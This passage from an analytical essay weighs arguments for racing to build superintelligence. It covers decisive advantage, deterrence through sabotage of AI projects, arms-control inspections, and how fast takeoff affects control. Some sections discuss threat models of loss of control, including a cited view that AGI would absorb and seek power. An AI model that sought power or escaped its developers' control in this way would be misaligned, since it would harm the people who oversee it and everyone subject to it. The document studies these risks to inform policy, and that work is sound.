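The total risk would also be 28% if the careless company came first. Coming first therefore reduces the risk only if the careful company uses those two months to change what happens next. For instance, it might use its AI to strengthen society's defences, as Amodei expects careful developers to do. If this halved the risk from the careless company's system, the total would fall to 19%.

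The winner might try to stop the careless company instead. People at MIRI discussed using a limited AI to melt the world's AI chips. Dai objects that the race would restart the next day as everyone built new chips. The winner would have to keep destroying them, which would require a very large advantage, or persuade governments to ban them.

A small group with so much power would also be dangerous, and Dai thinks most people would never have agreed to let MIRI have it. Byrnes replies that an international project would face the same problem, since its leaders could also end up with the power to change the world. He thinks somebody will build superintelligence eventually, so critics have to show that another plan is better, not just that this one is terrible. This is a fair demand, but critics who think governments could delay superintelligence for decades do have another plan.

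OpenAI's founders hoped to avoid concentrating power. Brockman wrote in 2016 that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. Altman still says that nobody should control the technology alone and that companies should share it widely. If AI's safety depends on sharing it, who builds it first matters much less. OpenAI would still have a reason to stay close to the frontier, in case a rival got there first and refused to share.

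## Which assumptions can be held together

Each of the five arguments for racing relies on its own assumptions, and someone who combines several arguments has to defend all of their assumptions together. In the table below, an assumption is required if the argument fails without it, and helpful if it only strengthens the argument.

| Argument | Transformative AI is near | Takeoff is fast | Coming first has lasting effects | Rivals will press on | The winner can control its AI |
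|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first to control AI gains a decisive advantage | Helpful | Helpful | Required | Required | Required |
| Democracies must lead | Helpful | Helpful | Required | Required | Required |
| A lead buys time for safety | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Required | Required |
| Careful developers should get there first | Required | Helpful | Required | Required | Required |
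| Sooner is better | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Required |

Some entries depend on which version of the argument is meant. A careful company that only wants to influence its competitors can do so from second place. Someone who thinks a lead of a few months would be decisive has to assume a fast takeoff, while someone who expects wealth and chips to widen the lead over many years does not.

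The only assumption that all five arguments require is that developers can control the AI they build. Even a person who just wants cures sooner needs AI that does what its developers ask. A fast takeoff helps four of the five arguments, but it also makes control harder, so an advocate who relies on both has to explain how developers would keep control during a fast takeoff.

### The Manhattan Trap

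Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. For the sake of argument, they accept advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally, putting their own survival first. From these assumptions they derive three dangers that a country would have to avoid to win: war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of its own democracy.

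War becomes likely because a government that expects to be at its rival's mercy has a strong reason to destroy the rival's data centres and chip factories. It has to attack before the rival's project is finished, since by assumption nothing it did afterwards would work. It might hope that a limited attack, with hackers or conventional missiles, would not bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a war game risk nothing, so this is only modest evidence about real governments.

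A country could avoid this danger in three ways, but each weakens the case for racing:

- Its rival might not have realised what superintelligence could do. But then the rival is not racing to build it, and there is much less need to hurry.
- It might keep its project secret. But the project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, all of which a rival could watch.
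- Its rival might expect to win and so see no need to attack. But then the race must be very close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

A government might still want to get ahead of a rival that has not recognized AI's importance, before the rival does so. Aschenbrenner expected China to recognize it. But a government with this plan would work quietly, and American leaders have done the opposite.

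Theft creates a further dilemma. If foreign spies can steal the leader's research, the rival keeps up and the leader gains little. If they can't, the rival may decide that it has to attack. Very tight security also tends to concentrate the project in a few places, which makes it easier to bomb. A rival might even steal a model and still attack, because if it lacked the chips to run many copies, it would know exactly how far behind it was.

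Katzke and Futerman argue that people are more likely to lose control of a superintelligence if the technology would be decisive, but they take no position on how likely that loss is overall. An AI that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its makers. To be decisive, it would also have to outclass the other advanced AI systems of its day, so its abilities would probably have to grow extremely fast. Researchers would then have little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on one generation might fail on the next.

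They think a lead that widened slowly would probably never become decisive, because rivals would see it growing and respond. Sytsma's simulations support this view, except where AI speeds up AI research.

Even a country that kept control of its AI would face the third danger, because the few people in charge of the AI would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over the rest of the world. An AI that replaced soldiers would have to put the constitution above its operators' instructions. Lawyers, legislators and philosophers would need time to work out how to design it that way, and a hurried, secret project would leave most of them out.

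### Why it may be a game of trust

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, or assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. That threshold is low, but it depends on rating racing alone at only 2. Someone who thought a country racing alone would probably escape war, keep control and remain a democracy might rate that outcome at 12, and then racing would be better whatever the rival did.

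A rational government might gamble with human survival. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence with a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and then either lose control or dominate the United States. An American government that regards domination as no better than extinction will build superintelligence, because it prefers a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance.

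Different assumptions could easily reverse the government's choice. If inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, holding back would be safer. If the government instead thought domination half as bad as extinction, and a Chinese project also had a 10% risk of losing control, the expected harm from holding back would be 20% × (10% + 90% × 0.5), or 11% of the harm of extinction. Building would then be only slightly better than holding back.

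Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres and would look different from most civilian AI. They rely on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology without looking into the rest of the economy.

Vaynman and Volpe are much less hopeful about arms control for AI in their own chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. They put AI in a "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are often identical and inspectors would have to pry into both. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance with special hardware or watermarks.

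The two positions are compatible if an agreement covers only the training of the most advanced systems. But companies now train their commercial models in some of the world's largest data centres, so inspectors would have to distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from the training of an ordinary commercial model. Katzke and Futerman also concede that their plan would be harder to carry out if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

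### Sabotage as a deterrent

While Katzke and Futerman treat the threat of attack as a reason not to race, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to use that threat to prevent a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes "mutually assured AI malfunction", a name modelled on mutually assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, each major power would be ready to disable any project aimed at superintelligence, starting with covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, and using missiles only as a last resort. If every power expected this, none would gain by trying to dominate the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this would cost less than racing and be more likely to keep a country safe.

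If rivals would try harder to stop a country from building superintelligence the more complete its victory would be, the argument from decisive advantage undermines itself. A country could still gain modest advantages from AI, because rivals would have no reason to risk a war over those.

The deterrent depends on governments being able to detect which projects are dangerous. A data centre looks much the same from outside whatever model is training inside it, so a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

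Each government also has to think that its rivals regard superintelligence as either decisive or extremely dangerous, or it will not expect an attack. A leader who considered the idea science fiction would not be deterred, and might not understand why the attacks had begun.

Sabotage could escalate to missiles because milder forms may not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, precisely targeted damage, even in wars between countries with skilled hackers. One exception, the Stuxnet program, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium.

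Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, identifies another problem, which is that victims of covert sabotage may not know whom to blame. This weakens the threat of retaliation, which countries partly rely on to deter attacks. The least dangerous attacks are therefore also the hardest to deter, and two countries might secretly do each other a good deal of damage before either had decided to start a conflict.

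Deterrence could even make AI less safe. A government that used AI to watch its rivals and sabotage their projects would need systems good at gaining power over people who resisted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how much this would add to the danger, since governments would train AI to favour their own side anyway. They do not decide whether deterrence is worth trying. They think it might provide time for a safer agreement, though too much hostility could make one impossible.

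### Whether a frightened rival would attack

Rendall and colleagues also warn of three dangers, but their list includes being overtaken by a rival instead of the threat to democracy. They doubt, however, that a government would attack its rival's AI projects on purpose. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and leaders may dismiss it as fantasy. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from training computer programs.

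This has some historical support. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and raised the idea of joint action with Moscow, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. If the United States would not attack when China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, it is less likely to attack now that China has hundreds of warheads.

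But Rendall and his co-authors think a government might take the risk if it could see that an intelligence explosion had begun on the other side. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was willing to risk nuclear war to prevent a much smaller shift in power. They also describe ways in which war could begin without a deliberate attack on AI:

- Faster weapons leave less time to think, and a country that is losing ground might let computers decide when to launch its missiles. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated nuclear retaliation, is a precedent.
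- Both sides might go into a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that hackers had already disabled some of its weapons.
- Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise the stakes in a dispute that could already lead to war.

Leaders who do not believe in superintelligence are less likely to deliberately attack a rival's project, but they are also careless about controlling their own. As they come to believe in it, they should take more care over their own projects and become more afraid of their rival's. An advocate of racing therefore cannot assume both that the Chinese government will be too sceptical to interfere and that the US government will be alarmed enough to use its lead to work on safety, unless there is a reason the two would interpret the same evidence so differently.

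What governments believe may matter more than whether they are right. If Fearon is right that AI would not defeat nuclear deterrence, there is much less to gain by racing, but Mueller points out that a government could attack because it feared that AI would. So the two countries could face all the danger of a contest for world domination that neither could win. On the other hand, Mueller thinks China might prefer not to interfere. It could let American companies do the expensive work, steal the results and put them to better use in its factories. In that case China would not attack, but the American lead would be short.

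Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her chapter of the collection that a faster race could make war less likely. She thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how capable anyone else's AI is. Quick, visible progress would shorten this period, and AI could then help leaders predict how a crisis would unfold. She may be right that uncertainty is dangerous, but her argument depends on governments revealing roughly what their AI can do. A country hoping for a decisive advantage has a strong reason to hide this, so the race she defends is very different from the one Aschenbrenner recommends.

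### Fast takeoff and control

A fast takeoff turns a short lead into a large gap in capability, but gives researchers less time to check each new system. Someone who averages the chance of a decisive lead and the chance of control separately across fast and slow takeoffs, then multiplies the two averages, will therefore overestimate the chance of getting both.

Suppose that fast and slow takeoff are equally likely. In a fast takeoff, a lead is decisive with probability 0.8, and the winner keeps control with probability 0.3. In a slow takeoff, a lead is decisive with probability 0.2, and the winner keeps control with probability 0.8. If decisiveness and control are otherwise independent, the chance of getting both is

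0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.20

On average, a lead is decisive with probability 0.5 and the winner keeps control with probability 0.55. Multiplying these averages gives a 0.275 chance of both, which is more than a third too high. It also understates the chance of the worst result, in which the leader builds overwhelmingly powerful AI and cannot control it.

| Outcome | Actual probability | Estimate from averages |
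|---|---|---|
| The lead is decisive and the winner keeps control | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| The lead is decisive and the winner loses control | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| The lead is not decisive and the winner keeps control | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| The lead is not decisive and the winner loses control | 0.15 | 0.225 |

All these figures assume that the country comes first. If it has a 60% chance of doing so, its chance of a decisive advantage that it can use falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

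The result reverses if a fast takeoff makes control more likely. If the winner kept control with probability 0.8 in a fast takeoff and 0.3 in a slow one, the chance of both a decisive lead and control would be 0.35, and multiplying the averages would underestimate it. This could happen if AI sped up safety research more than other work. The result also reverses if leads are more often decisive in a slow takeoff, perhaps because the leader has more time to build factories and grow rich. Swapping only the original 0.8 and 0.2 for decisiveness also gives 0.35. Multiplying the averages gives the right answer if either control or decisiveness is equally likely at both speeds.

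Changing the chance of fast takeoff does not reverse the result. At 90%, for example, the true figure is 0.23 and the figure calculated from the averages is 0.26.

With the original numbers, a country that comes first has a 24% chance of a controlled, decisive advantage in a fast takeoff and a 16% chance in a slow one. The fast takeoff is no longer better for it if the chance of control there falls below 20%, and the race might push it that low. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2025 that outside experts typically had days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. He accepts that companies had become more efficient at testing, but thinks competition also shortened the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

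Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same connection to answer people who expect an intelligence explosion to give somebody a decisive advantage. A country has such an advantage only if it still controls its AI, and the explosion that widens its lead also makes it more likely to lose control. They do not claim to have shown that control would fail, but anyone who uses an intelligence explosion to argue for racing needs some reason to think that the country could still control its AI as it rapidly improved.

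### Inevitable AI and short leads

People who think careful developers should build transformative AI first often say that somebody will build it soon anyway. But if many developers could build it soon, the winner will probably not be far ahead.

The table shows how the number of developers affects the winner's lead, and how much longer the world would wait if one of them gave up. It is based on a hypothetical case in which each developer works independently, would take five years on average, and has the same chance of succeeding in every month until it does.

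| Developers | Average lead over the second developer | Average delay if one gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 2½ years |
| 6 | 1 year | 2 months |
| 11 | 6 months | About 17 days |

The more replaceable a developer is, the less it gains by winning. With eleven developers, any one of them giving up would make almost no difference, but the winner would have an average of only six months before another developer had the same technology. With two developers, the winner would have five years, but either could delay AI by years if it stopped.

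Copying and theft would probably bring real developers closer together than they are in the example. A developer with far more computing power than anyone else could have a longer lead, but it could then slow AI progress by stopping its own development.

An advocate can escape this problem by claiming only that somebody will build AI eventually. The nearest rival might then be ten years behind, which leaves plenty of time for safety. But a developer in that position has time to slow down, and racing would bring forward a danger that was still ten years away.

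Advocates of racing can also argue that even a short lead will be decisive because takeoff will be fast. They must then assume that the winner is likely to keep control of AI during a fast takeoff. So the claims that AI is inevitable soon, that winning matters enormously, and that the winner can keep control are consistent only if alignment can advance about as quickly as AI itself.

### Easy and hard alignment

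If alignment is easy, it matters little whether a careful developer comes first, and the winner could share its alignment method with rivals. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that stop unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. No government wants its rival to lose control of a nuclear weapon, and the same should be true of superintelligence.

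But easy alignment makes the democratic argument stronger, because a dictator could then count on AI to obey. Similarly, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that learning that AI is unlikely to seize power for itself may be a reason to worry more about people who would use it to seize power.

They also warn that a country could have perfectly aligned AI and still lose control of its future. People might misuse obedient AI or go to war over it. A series of rapid disruptions might overwhelm society, or competition might lead people to hand machines one decision after another until nobody was really in charge.

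At the other extreme, Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that if the race continues, none of the competitors will win, because AI itself will. He expects AGI to "absorb and seek power rather than grant it", because people could not understand or predict something so much faster and more capable than they are. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and he thinks AI tools without AGI's combination of independence, breadth and intelligence could provide most of the benefits.

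Aguirre is more certain than the evidence allows, since nobody has tried to control a system of this kind. But advocates of racing face a problem even if they are less certain than he is. If they think there is a 95% chance that nobody could control superintelligence, there is at most a 5% chance that it would do what the winner wanted. The winner's nationality and good intentions would matter only within that 5%.

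The safety arguments for racing therefore work best if alignment is moderately hard, and the arguments about power work best if it is easy. Someone can combine them by saying that alignment is hard enough that a careless company would fail at it but a determined dictatorship would not. This is possible, because a dictatorship might be very careful about any technology that could threaten its power. But if the Chinese government is that careful, it is a poor example of the reckless rival that a careful developer has to beat.

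### When racing remains defensible

Several combinations of assumptions avoid these conflicts.

If takeoff is slow, leads are seldom decisive and AI is fairly likely to stay under control, a country can reasonably try to stay ahead for ordinary economic and military reasons. It can invest in AI, adopt it quickly and protect its secrets. The gains from leading are too small to give rivals much reason to start a war, or to justify cutting corners on safety.

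A race to a decisive advantage is defensible if takeoff is fast and AI speeds up alignment research at least as much as it speeds up AI research. The leader must also be able to prevent theft, and its rivals must be unwilling or unable to stop it by force. These conditions depend on the leader's conduct as well as the technology, because the leader must have secured its laboratories beforehand and must be willing to stop if alignment falls behind.

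A careful company can defend entering the race if alignment is moderately hard, the company is much safer than the developers it would displace, and its entry barely speeds up the rest of the field. It must also have enough of a lead or enough influence to affect what the others do.

Someone who cares only about getting the benefits sooner needs no assumptions about rivals. They have to believe that hurrying adds very little risk, and they have to give little weight to future generations.

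The remaining case is a rival that is certain to race and indifferent to risk, two properties that should be considered separately. Suppose a permanent loss of control counts as a harm of 100, domination by the rival as 20 and victory with control as 0. Suppose also that if our country races, it has a 60% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 20% risk of losing control.

| Rival that is certain to race | Its risk of losing control if we hold back | Its risk if we race | Expected harm if we hold back | Expected harm if we race |
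|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 50% | 60% | 60 | 39 |
| Careful when nobody presses it | 10% | 30% | 28 | 30 |

Racing is clearly better against the rival that is indifferent to risk, unless it adds more than about 21 points of other harm, such as war. The more careful rival is just as certain to race, but holding back is slightly better in that case. Being sure that the other side will race is therefore not enough to justify racing. The choice also depends on how dangerously the rival would behave and how much of that danger comes from our own pressure.

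The case for racing also requires a lead large enough to stop the reckless rival from finishing its own system, or some defence against what that rival builds.

A government that puts its own survival first cares about losing control. It may still take terrible risks out of fear, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials could accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind. But a frightened government might slow down if it could see that its rival had done so. Indifference is more likely in a company or small group whose leaders think the danger is imaginary. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most such projects are far from the frontier, and governments can stop them without racing, by regulating them or refusing them chips.
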